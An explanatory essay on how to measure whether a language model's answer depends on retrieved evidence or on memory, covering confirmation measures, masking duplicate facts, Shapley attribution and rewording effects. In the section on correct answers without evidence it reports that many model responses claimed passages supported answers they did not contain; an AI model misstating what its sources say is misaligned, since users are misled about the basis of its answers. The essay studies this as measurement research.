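An experimenter can carry out part of Howson's thought experiment by asking a model the question without the passage. But the model still has whatever it learned in training, perhaps from the same encyclopaedia article. Carrying out the rest would require an otherwise identical model that had never learned the date.

It would be hard to keep a model from learning one particular fact, for much the same reason that a person can't easily set one aside. Even if a developer deleted every text that gave the year of the Moon landing, other texts would mention that President Nixon telephoned the astronauts, that he took office in January 1969, and that the landing met Kennedy's goal of reaching the Moon before the end of the decade. Together, these facts imply that the landing was in 1969.

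The comparison is also weaker because the philosophers' problem concerns support rather than dependence. Mercury's orbit plainly supports Einstein's theory, so a measure of support that scores it at zero is wrong. A low score for support would also be wrong in cases B and C, since the passage states the answer in both. But a low score for dependence is right in case C, where the model would probably have answered 1969 whatever the passage said. A solution that restored full credit to all old evidence would correct the score for case B but make the score for case C misleading.

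### Christensen's measure S

Christensen argues that D measures only the *further* support that evidence could give if we became certain of it. It leaves out the support that our present confidence in the evidence already gives. That second part is P(h) − P(h|¬e), the amount by which the hypothesis would become less probable if the evidence were false. Adding the two parts gives the measure S:

S = P(h|e) − P(h|¬e)

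S also equals D divided by P(¬e). This follows because P(h) is a weighted average:

P(h) = P(e) × P(h|e) + P(¬e) × P(h|¬e)

P(h|e) − P(h) = P(¬e) × [P(h|e) − P(h|¬e)]

In Christensen's example, someone has rolled a fair die out of sight. The hypothesis is that the number is odd, and the evidence is that it is low (1, 2 or 3). Two of the three low numbers are odd, but only one of the three high numbers is. The table compares the scores before and after a new observation raises the probability of a low number to 99%.

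| Measure | Low number 50% probable | Low number 99% probable |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| R | 0.288 | 0.005 |
| L | 0.693 | 0.015 |
| Z | 0.333 | 0.010 |
| S | 0.333 | 0.333 |

S doesn't change, because the observation affects how probable a low number is but not how many of the low numbers are odd. L and Z avoid the ceiling for probable hypotheses, but they fall with the others when the evidence itself is nearly certain.

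To apply S to a language model, we can use the edited-evidence probability in place of P(h|¬e):

| Case | Evidence-given probability | Edited-evidence probability | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unknown fact | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| B: known fact, model follows the text | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| C: known fact, model ignores the text | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

S has similar values in cases A and B and a different value in case C, although PMI was 45 times higher in case A than in case B. The calculation of S doesn't use the answer's probability without the evidence, so prior knowledge doesn't limit the score.

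However, the edited passage makes one specific contrary claim, that the landing happened in 1974, whereas the plain negation of the original would say only that it did not happen in 1969. The choice of claim can affect the score. A model might follow a passage that says 1974 but not one that says 1874, and S would then be high for the first edit and low for the second.

The experimenter also cannot calculate S from D to avoid running the model with the edited evidence. That calculation would require the probability that the passage gives the original date. If the evidence-free probability of 0.90 were an average of the original-evidence and edited-evidence probabilities, weighted by how likely the passage was to give each date, the weight on the original date would have to be 0.91 in case B and 0.38 in case C. Both models give 1969 the same probability without a passage, so there is no obvious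 reason for these weights to differ so much.

The edit must also contradict the answer. Christensen considers the hypothesis that there are at least five trees in the world and the evidence that someone called Jocko has at least four in his back yard. S is almost zero, because we would be sure of the hypothesis whether or not Jocko had any trees. Similarly, a passage might mention a newspaper from July 1969 that reported the Moon landing. Replacing the Moon landing with a football match removes the support for 1969 without contradicting it. A model that knows the date would still answer 1969, and the ceiling would return.

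What a model knows can also make its answer more dependent on a passage. Suppose a model is asked who was the American president when a bridge opened, and the passage says the bridge opened in 1962. A model that knows when each president served will answer Kennedy, or Eisenhower if the passage says 1954 instead. The answer depends on both the passage and the model's memory, so the use of memory doesn't by itself show that the model ignored the evidence.

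### Objections to S

S always gives a piece of evidence and its negation equal and opposite scores, a symmetry that Eells and Fitelson reject. In their card example, S is 0.51 when we learn that the card is the seven of spades and −0.51 when we learn that it isn't, although the second fact barely changes the probability that the card is black. This is a serious fault in a measure of support, but it doesn't matter when an experimenter compares two passages. There it means only that changing 1969 to 1974 has the same effect as changing it back, with the sign reversed.

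Eells and Fitelson also objected that S breaks a rule that D, R, L and Z all obey. The rule is that two pieces of evidence confirm a hypothesis equally if they leave it equally probable. Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, thought Eells and Fitelson had defended this rule too weakly and argued for it directly.

In the main example, a detective suspects that a murderer escaped through a forest and finds the murder weapon there. The detective could report that the weapon was in the forest, or that it was in sector 12, one of the forest's hundred equal sectors. Before the discovery, the probability that the murderer escaped through the forest is 0.5. The probability that the weapon is in the forest is 0.7 if the murderer went that way and 0.001 otherwise. If it is in the forest, it is equally likely to be in any sector.

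| Report | Probability of the route if true | Probability of the route if false | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is in the forest | 0.999 | 0.231 | 0.77 |
| The weapon is in sector 12 | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.50 |

Adding the sector lowers S, although the sector is irrelevant to the murderer's route. The other four measures give both reports the same score. Climenhaga concludes that S probably doesn't capture any legitimate sense of confirmation.

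This objection is much weaker against a test with edited passages. Suppose a passage says that a library opened on a wet Tuesday in 1931. Its literal negation would be true if the library had opened on a dry Tuesday in 1931, so S in its original form would be lower than for a passage that gave only the year. But the experimenter can change 1931 to 1947 and keep "a wet Tuesday" in both passages, so the extra detail needn't affect the score.

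Climenhaga considers a score of this kind in a footnote, one that compares the evidence with its negation plus some further claim. The objection is that the choice of claim is arbitrary. That is a good reason not to use the score as a general theory of confirmation, but in an experiment the choice determines what is being tested. Editing the year or the weather in a passage tests whether the answer depends on that detail. The experimenter needs to report which detail changed and what replaced it.

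The rule about equal confirmation is also unsuitable for measuring dependence. A model might give 1969 a probability of 0.98 whether a textbook or an anonymous post states that date, but follow only the textbook when the source gives a different date. Its answer depends more on the textbook, so the two sources should get different scores even though they lead to the same probability for 1969.

Sprenger points out that if the evidence is completely certain, P(¬e) is zero, so calculating P(h|¬e) in the usual way means dividing by zero. This problem doesn't arise for a language model, because the experimenter can always run the model on the edited passage.

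### Measuring what the model knows

Experimenters can also measure the model's memory separately. The simplest way is a *closed-book* test, in which the model answers the same questions without the evidence. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, did this with 98 questions about Mexican financial regulation, selected because the retrieved passages contained every fact needed to answer them. Ten models each answered between 95 and 98 questions correctly with the passages, and between 16 and 36 without them.

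| Model | Correct with evidence | Correct without evidence | Gain (percentage points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 16 | 80.6 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 22 | 77.6 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97 | 28 | 70.4 | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 98 | 36 | 63.3 | 100% |

The ceiling affects these totals just as it affects single answers. GPT-OSS-120B gained the most from the evidence because it answered the fewest questions correctly without it, but it still got three questions wrong when the evidence contained the answers. Kimi K3 gained the least and got every question right with the evidence. The gain in percentage points corresponds to D, and the gain as a share of the possible gain corresponds to Z.

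The low closed-book scores are good evidence that the models couldn't have answered most of the questions from memory. But the closed-book prompt let models decline to answer, while the prompt with the passages required an answer. Hu and colleagues compared the two prompts on 56 other questions for which they had retrieved no evidence. Eight of the ten models did about equally well with both, but Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.5 points higher and Claude Sonnet 5 10.7 points higher when they had to answer. A closed-book test can therefore miss some of what a model knows. AI judges marked all the answers, and no expert in the field had verified the reference answers.

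An experimenter can use the closed-book results to exclude the questions a model can already answer. The remaining questions are like case A, where a likelihood contrast works well. But this doesn't show what happened on the 16 to 36 questions that each model could answer without the evidence, where cases B and C are hard to tell apart.

### Correct answers without the evidence

For nine questions in the same collection, at least one model answered correctly even though the retrieved text lacked the necessary facts. The models usually noted that the fact came from outside the documents. A benchmark built on the assumption that every retrieved passage contains the answer would have counted these answers as successful uses of evidence.

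Hu and colleagues also used AI to classify 314 responses from nine models to the 35 questions with missing or incomplete evidence. The AI labelled 29% of the responses as correct from memory, 38% as claiming that the text supported an answer it did not contain, and only 9% as declining to answer. Nobody has checked these labels, so they give only a rough idea of how common each type of response was.

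When evidence arrives in stages, as in a video or a series of searches, an experimenter can check whether the model answered before the relevant evidence arrived. If a model gives the right date after the first search, and the only document containing that date arrives in the third, the document can't have caused the answer. The model may have remembered the date, guessed it or worked it out from something else. But the test can't show that an answer did depend on the document, because a model that answers after the third search may have known the date all along.

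Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, withheld the images from 1,116 questions about experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. Accuracy fell for all 28 models they tested, by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Average accuracy with the images was about 36%, so the models kept roughly three-fifths of their accuracy without the images. Han and colleagues had tried to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone, but the wording, the answer options and general scientific knowledge evidently still helped.

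Models noted that the visual evidence was missing and declined to answer in only 9.2% of the 31,248 responses they gave without images, though the rate varied widely between models. The prompt asked for an answer, so the low figure partly reflects the instructions. Some of the comparisons used slightly different versions of the input. The test gives a baseline for each model's accuracy without the images, but it doesn't distinguish memory from lucky guesses or show whether a model used the image on questions it could also answer without one.

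### Matched real and invented documents

An experimenter can write evidence about things a model can't know instead of measuring what it knows. Christensen suggests that when we judge a piece of evidence, we often ask how important it would be if it were our only evidence about the hypothesis. A document about an invented company or war puts a language model close to that situation.

This is the approach of MemoReason, the test with invented versions of Wikipedia introductions. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for every document, because replacing details at random would have produced nonsense. If the original reported 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the replacement numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order. Software then found numbers that satisfied the rules, and searches checked that the invented names did not already exist. An AI system drafted the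 questions and rules, but people had to correct almost half of the question–answer pairs.

Accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points overall, but the size of the fall varied widely by kind of question. For one model, accuracy fell by 15.7 points on questions that required inferences other than arithmetic or working with dates. When the answer was stated in the text, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and the fall was statistically significant for six of the nine models.

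Some reasoning questions had the same answer in the real and invented documents. On these, the change in accuracy ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models did significantly worse. If unfamiliar names had simply made the documents harder to read, accuracy should have fallen on these questions too. The smaller effect suggests that familiarity with the original facts mattered, although the two groups contained different questions.

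The ceiling also complicates comparisons between models here. Across all the questions, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 93.7% to 90.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both fell by about 3.4 points, but Claude's error rate rose by a factor of 1.78 and GPT-OSS-120B's by a factor of 1.53, so Tighidet and colleagues report both the drop in accuracy and the rise in error rate. Giving a model more time to reason did not remove the gap between real and invented documents. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points with little reasoning and 4.4 points with the most.

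A model has no memory of the facts in invented documents, so correct answers about them are strong evidence that it *can* answer from a text. They don't show whether it does so when the facts are familiar. Claude scored 92.3% on the invented documents, so it could probably have taken most of its answers about the real documents from the text, but it might still have recalled some of them.

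## What happens when the same fact appears in several places?

A passage can seem unimportant because the model already knows the answer, and also because another passage gives the same fact. Suppose a newspaper article and a council report both say that a library opened in 1931, and the model has no memory of the date. A second pair of documents gives the year of the Moon landing, which the model learned in training. These invented numbers are the probabilities of the right answer:

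| Documents kept | Library: 1931 | Moon landing: 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| article only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| report only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| both | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Leave-one-out, which deletes one document at a time, gives both the article and the report a score of zero because each is enough without the other, even though together they raised the probability of 1931 from 0.02 to 0.95. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with royalties. If two people own almost identical data and a developer pays royalties by leave-one-out, both may receive nothing, even if the model needed that data.

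### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the contributors. We add the documents one at a time and record how much each one raises the answer's probability when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. If v(S) is the probability of the answer when the model sees only the documents in the set S, the value of document i out of n is:

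φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S come before i. In the library example, the article adds 0.93 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the article and the report each have a Shapley value of 0.465. If the probabilities were exactly 0 and 1, each document would get one half. Leave-one-out counts only what a document adds when it comes last.

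*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists four conditions and says only the Shapley value meets all of them. The documents' values must add up to the total, documents that contribute equally to every combination must get equal values, and a document that never contributes must get zero. When two results are added together, each document's value must be the sum of its values for the separate results.

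The model's memory acts as another source of the same fact. Deleting both documents about the Moon landing lowers the probability of 1969 by only 0.08, to 0.90, so each document gets 0.04 of the credit. If we could delete the memory too, and any one of the three sources were enough, each would get one third of the credit. But the memory is present in every run, so the documents share credit only for the probability they add to it. An experimenter can test whether the model follows the documents by changing the year in both of them. Changing it in only one makes the documents conflict.

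### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an event *overdetermined* if it had several causes, each enough to produce it. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The simplest counterfactual account of causation counts something as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it, so on that account neither stone caused the window to break. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, had no firm opinion about such cases and declined to use them as tests.

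The simple counterfactual account of basing has the same problem. Suppose a woman reads two reliable forecasts of rain, and either alone would have convinced her. She would still expect rain if she had missed one of them, so the account implies that she bases her belief on neither.

One fix is to remove one source and test whether the other then makes a difference. In the library example, this gives the article full credit, because without the report, the article raises the probability of 1931 from 0.02 to 0.95. But this test can also credit a source that played no part. If two people throw stones at a window and one stone arrives slightly earlier, the other flies through the empty frame, though it would have broken the window by itself. Similarly, a model may take the date from the article and not use the report, although the report would have been enough.

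### How common are copies?

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often long documents repeat the facts that test questions ask about. It uses 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, which covers long PDFs, and 200 from MMDocRAG, which gives a model 15 short texts and images to cite from. Both tests come with marked evidence for each question. For one question about voters' opinions of an election campaign, the marked evidence is a chart on page 7 showing 92%. The same figure also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

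A *copy* is any other place that establishes the fact by itself. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, whereas a loose copy might say "about a third" for 33%. Places that establish the fact only when combined don't count.

The AI model Claude searched the documents and labelled the copies. To check its work, two people reviewed 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels or each other's. Claude had found copies for 30 of these questions, and the reviewers confirmed strict copies for 28 of them. Both reviewers also found copies for 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free, so Claude's labels probably undercount copies. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

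Claude labelled 19.5% of the questions in the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, and 28.1% of those in MMDocRAG, as having a strict copy outside the marked evidence. Correcting for the reviewers' findings raises these figures to 30–33% and 34–36%, but the correction relies on only 15 questions labelled copy-free from each test. The rate was 43% in an earlier sample, which Yuan and colleagues used to develop their labelling rules, and they couldn't fully explain the difference. Copies were most common in financial reports, at 54% of questions, and least common in tutorial slides, at 4%.

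Copies also make citation scores unreliable. Strict copies of a required fact made up 11.4% of the citations that MMDocRAG counted as wrong. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies, one fine-tuned Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th among 91 systems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy over systems that cited one sufficient source.

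### Masking one copy or all of them

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave models six pages containing the marked evidence, any known copies and some irrelevant material. They covered the marked evidence with grey boxes and asked the question again, then did the same with every known instance of the fact. For the one model that read text instead of images, they replaced the lines with a marker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct.

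| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-4B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers about facts with copies | 29 | 26 | 32 | 25 |
| Marked evidence masked | 86% | 77% | 94% | 76% |
| Every instance masked | 31% | 31% | 53% | 20% |
| Survived only the first mask | 55% | 46% | 41% | 56% |
| Facts without known copies, marked evidence masked | 16% | 20% | 33% | 11% |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking the marked evidence made no difference, but masking every instance of the fact made the model fail. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the masks themselves don't explain the result.

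Some answers stayed the same even when every known instance of the fact was masked, often because the value was still visible in a logo or picture. Memory was a minor factor. GPT-6.1 Sol could answer 4 of its 32 questions without the document, and each other model could answer at most one of the experiment's 154 questions.

Yuan and colleagues decided in advance that no more than 20% of correct answers should survive masking when the fact had no known copy and the model couldn't supply it without the document. InternVL3, at 20.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at 28.4%, exceeded this limit. In most of the surviving cases, the fact was still somewhere on the pages, so some of these facts did have copies. Unnoticed copies can't inflate the main result, because an answer that relies on one survives both masks. The experiment shows what happens when the prompt contains a copy, but it doesn't measure how often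 masking misleads in ordinary use, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose many facts with copies. Each percentage also comes from only 25 to 32 answers.

They separate three questions that experimenters easily confuse:

- **Is this region necessary?** Mask the region and see whether the answer changes.
- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** Mask every instance of the fact.
- **Which copy did the model read?** No combination of masks can settle this.

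Suppose a newspaper article and a council report both give the year as 1931. One model takes the year from the article and turns to the report only if the article is missing, while another model does the reverse. Both answer correctly when we mask either document and fail when we mask both, so masking gives the same results for the two models even though they use different documents. Changing the year in one document doesn't help much either, because it only shows which document a model follows when the two disagree. Only evidence from inside the model could show which one it used when they agreed.

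Some systems mask the region a model cites and withhold the answer if it doesn't change. These systems can withhold correct answers when the same fact appears elsewhere. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked evidence, such a system would withhold 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies. Masking can also distort a benchmark that uses it to select questions. DocAttriBench keeps questions for which masking picks out one clear source, and it retained 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with them. Yuan and colleagues had no record of why each question was dropped, so they treat the link between copies and lower retention as a correlation.

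### Removing copies together

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the copies. Yuan and colleagues therefore built an automatic version of *set-level masking*:

1. A model reads the region under test and writes down the fact, along with its key numbers and phrases.
2. A search finds other text that contains those phrases or closely matches the fact.
3. The model checks whether each result establishes the same fact by itself.
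4. The experimenter masks the region and every result that passes the check.

The automatic method lowered the survival rate from 76–86% to 32–38% for the three smaller models. Masking whole blocks of text around every known instance lowered it to 20–24%, so the automatic method achieved 78% of that reduction. However, it found only about half of the pages that contained a copy, and about a third of the pages it selected contained none.

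A cruder method masks every block that contains one of the key phrases, even though a number such as 41% can appear in many places with different meanings. It lowered survival further, to 8–21%, but masked three times the area. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the questions about facts without copies, compared with 3.3% for the method with checking.

*Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that groups similar evidence before removing it. The system converts each piece of evidence to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups pieces with very similar numbers. It then removes one group at a time, generates new answers and measures how much they differ from the original. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with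 commercial models. With ten pieces of evidence, it requires up to ten sets of new answers.

The benefit of grouping was small. On 364 questions, the highest-scoring evidence came from the correct web page 79.9% of the time with grouping and 79.1% without it, a difference of about three questions. For answers in ordinary paragraphs, grouping lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.6%. Similar wording is an imperfect guide to shared facts. Test reports for two versions of a program may look almost identical but give different results. A chart and a sentence may also look different even though they give the same figure. The method also converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100, so it attributes the whole answer to the documents even if the model answered from memory.

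Shapley values don't require anyone to identify the copies, but they take a lot of computation. Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, and each extra document doubles the number. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) average over a random sample of the orders in which sentences can be added. With 50 orders and ten sentences, this takes about 500 evaluations. To make each evaluation faster, they trained a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is, using sentences that people had marked as supporting the answer. Its scores are therefore better suited to selecting relevant text than to measuring what a particular model used. To measure a model's own dependence, the experimenter has to run that model on each combination. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does this to give each retrieved document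 a Shapley value for each token of the output.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to divide credit among AI agents working on the same task without rerunning it. A language model reads the record of their work and traces which statements support the result. If either of two agents' work would have been enough on its own, each gets half the credit. In a medical test, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating every combination. However, the scores rely on a model's judgement of what supports what, so the method doesn't directly test what would have happened without a given agent.

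ContextCite, which deletes random sets of sentences, also divides credit among copies. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on their pages, a passage with copies received about a third of the score of a passage without them, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage without copies. But random deletion should give less total credit to a fact that appears many times. If one copy is enough, a copy matters only when all the others are missing. If each copy has an even chance of being kept, the others are all missing half the time when there are two copies, but only one time in 16 when there are five. The Shapley value would still give each of the five copies one fifth of the credit.

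### RISE

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a measure that credits a passage only for what it adds to everything else. For a passage Cᵢ and the model's output T, their RISE score is:

RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ;T | the other passages) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ;T | the other passages)

The score I is the mutual information between a passage and the output when the other passages are known. If two passages are exact duplicates, each is predictable from the other, so both score zero. The Shapley value would split the credit between them.

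RISE resembles leave-one-out in that both measure what a passage adds when it comes last. In a test with GPT-2 on 30 examples, the two methods had identical averages on both measures that Sengupta and colleagues reported. They also measured how much each method divided credit among duplicates, where a lower score is better. RISE scored 0.50, which was better than a method based on deletions (0.73) but worse than one based on attention weights (0.29).

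Sengupta and colleagues give an example that shows why duplicates are hard to score. Two people tell a visitor to turn left to reach a café, a third says to turn right, and the visitor turns left. Sengupta and colleagues think a good explanation should credit the person who said "left" first and give almost no credit to the one who repeated it. But their formula gives both people a score of zero, because it doesn't depend on who spoke first. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. This can't be true in general, since adding an exact copy of a passage reduces the original's score to zero.

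The Shapley value and RISE score duplicates differently because they measure different things. The Shapley value is better for dividing royalties or finding the passages that could account for an answer. RISE is better for finding a passage that someone could delete from a long prompt without losing information. Anyone who deletes a passage must recalculate the scores before deleting another, because two passages containing the same fact can both score zero even though deleting both would lose it. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) criticises the Shapley value for giving half the credit to each of two identical models, although either one is fully redundant. This objection is fair if the aim is to find what can be removed, but not if the aim is to share credit.

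### Independent evidence and copies

Confirmation theory gives a standard for how much a second document should count. L scores add up when the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, so two positive medical tests with independent errors, each with an L of 2.89 nats, have a combined L of 5.78 nats. But a photocopy of the first result would match it whether or not the patient had the disease, so once we know the first result, the photocopy's likelihood ratio is 1 and its L is zero.

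Real documents often fall between these extremes. Suppose there is some chance c that the second laboratory simply copied the first result, and otherwise it ran its own test. As before, the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. After one positive result, the likelihood ratio of the second is:

[c + (1 − c) × 0.90] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.05]

| Chance that the second laboratory copied | L of the second result | Probability of the disease after both |
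|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.89 | 0.245 |
| 10% | 1.84 | 0.102 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.032 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.018 |

When two results state the same fact, even a 10% chance that the second was copied from the first removes more than a third of the second's weight as evidence. Ten websites that repeat one press release therefore justify little more confidence in its claims than one of them would.

The photocopy would provide the full 2.89 nats of evidence to someone who had not seen the original. It supports the hypothesis as well as the original does, and a citation to either is correct. Confirmation theory fixes the total for both documents at 2.89 nats but does not determine how to divide it between them. The Shapley value gives each document 1.45 nats, while leave-one-out gives each zero.

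### How repetition changes models' answers

Language models don't always treat copies this way. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Pythia models answered questions about capital cities after reading a statement that named the wrong city. When the statement appeared twice, models of every size gave that city 85% to 97% of the time. Including it four or eight times had little further effect.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to the repetition itself. They gave 13 models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations, so memory couldn't help. With one table from each source, most models preferred the government's version to a social media user's. The researchers then strengthened the social media version in three ways:

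| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| In two tables from different users | 33.9 |
| In two tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| In one table attributed to two users | 6.2 |

Two independent users should count for more than one user who repeats a claim, and it shouldn't matter whether their shared claim appears in one table or two. But the models responded mainly to the number of tables. Telling them to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not by enough to restore their original preferences. For Gemma-3-4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect from 33.2 points to 7.2.

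Repeating a document in different words can have a similar effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers to contested yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for separate documents. But when an answer did reverse, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 separate documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

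Repetition matters much less when nothing contradicts the fact. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked 1,900 questions about fictional events. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% correctly with one document, 72.1% with five exact copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases. It answered 87.8% correctly with five separately written documents, including a news story, a blog post and an encyclopaedia article.

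Ross and colleagues attribute this gain to the variety of documents rather than to better information, because the gain remained when they used only documents that didn't contain the answer's exact words. But some kinds of document were much easier to use than others. On a larger set of questions, the same model answered 84.6% correctly from an encyclopaedia article alone and 61.9% from a social media post alone. Much of the gain could therefore come from including at least one clear document.

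These results complicate removal tests, because the same document can seem unimportant or decisive depending on whether another document contradicts it. When all the documents agree, deleting one copy usually changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives every copy a score near zero. But if two copies give 1931 and another document gives 1947, deleting either copy may change the answer, in which case both get high scores.

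## What happens when the answer or the evidence is reworded?

A likelihood score is calculated for one exact string of words, but dependence concerns what the words mean. If the question is when the first Moon landing happened, "It was in 1969" and "The first Moon landing took place in 1969" are the same answer, yet a model gives them separate probabilities.

Suppose a model already knows the year of the Moon landing, and the passage contains the second of those sentences. These invented numbers are the probabilities of three ways of giving the right answer:

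| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The first Moon landing took place in 1969." | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| "1969." | 0.60 | 0.07 | −2.15 |
| "It was in 1969." | 0.20 | 0.03 | −1.90 |
| Any of the three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The passage has only led the model to copy a sentence, without making the model any more likely to answer 1969. But if the experimenter scores that sentence, the PMI of 2.08 nats looks like strong dependence.

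The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the model doesn't know when a small-town library opened, and a passage raises the total probability of answers meaning 1931 from 0.02 to 0.95. Most of the increase goes to the passage's own sentence, "The library opened in 1931." If the model instead writes "It has been open since 1931", the probability of that string has risen only from 0.01 to 0.02. The string's PMI is 0.69 nats, although the PMI of its meaning is 3.86 nats.

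If s is a string and C is the set of all strings with the same meaning, the two effects separate exactly:

PMI of s = PMI of C + log [P(s|C,q,e) / P(s|C,q)]

The last term measures how the evidence changes the model's choice of words, given that it expresses that meaning. The two terms are 0 and 2.08 nats for the copied Moon sentence, and 3.86 and −3.17 nats for the reworded library answer.

The wording term can also raise the score of a familiar fact above the limit set by the probability of its meaning. A meaning with a probability of 0.90 without the evidence can score at most 0.105 nats, but if a particular sentence expressing it has a probability of 0.10, that sentence can score up to 2.30. A high PMI for a fact that the model already gives a high probability without the evidence is therefore a sign of copied wording. Substitution tests are less affected. If the edited passage contains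 the same sentence with 1974 in place of 1969, both passages make the same phrasing more likely, so much of its effect cancels.

### Surface-form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of an answer compete for probability. The paper studies multiple-choice tests in which the model's choice is the option with the highest probability. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. The right option can then get less probability than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms.

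They corrected for this with a form of PMI, dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". An option with unusual wording has a low probability in both places, so the division cancels the effect of the wording. On COPA, a test about causes and effects, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 85.2% to 89.2%. Across eight models, the method came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets.

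To check the explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. One question asks why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although both are good answers. They then put each reason first and scored the statement that the bar closed. Its log-probability was about −12 after either reason, because only one string was being scored and different wordings no longer competed for probability.

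So PMI can correct for wording only if the wording term in the formula above is close to zero. That is plausible when the input is a short question, but much less so when it is a retrieved passage full of sentences the model could copy.

Wording can matter a good deal even when the model is given no passage. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced the answer options in science tests with their most probable paraphrases. In one test of a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the log-likelihood of right options by 1.50 on average and of wrong options by 1.79, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

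### Grouping answers by meaning

A more direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning. Nobody can list every possible wording, so experimenters work from a sample:

1. Ask the question 20 times with the evidence and 20 times without it.
2. Pool the 40 answers and sort them into groups by meaning. In the usual test, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes, two answers belong together if a second model judges that each entails the other.
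3. Work out each group's probability in each condition, by counting its answers or by adding up the probabilities of its different strings.
4. Compare the two probabilities with PMI or another measure.

The grouping comes from *semantic entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) applies it to answers written with retrieved passages. If P(C) is the probability of a group, semantic entropy is:

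H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is zero when every answer means the same thing, even if the wording varies. On its own, it measures how uncertain the model is in one condition. A test of dependence has to compare two conditions using the same groups. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) keeps the groups the same by pooling the answers and sorting them once, but it compares models and clarified versions of a question rather than different evidence.

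*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares a model's answers to two prompts in a similar way. It uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' probabilities. In the Moon landing example, this distance is 0.70 if we treat each string as a separate answer and zero if we group the strings, provided the wrong answers don't change either.

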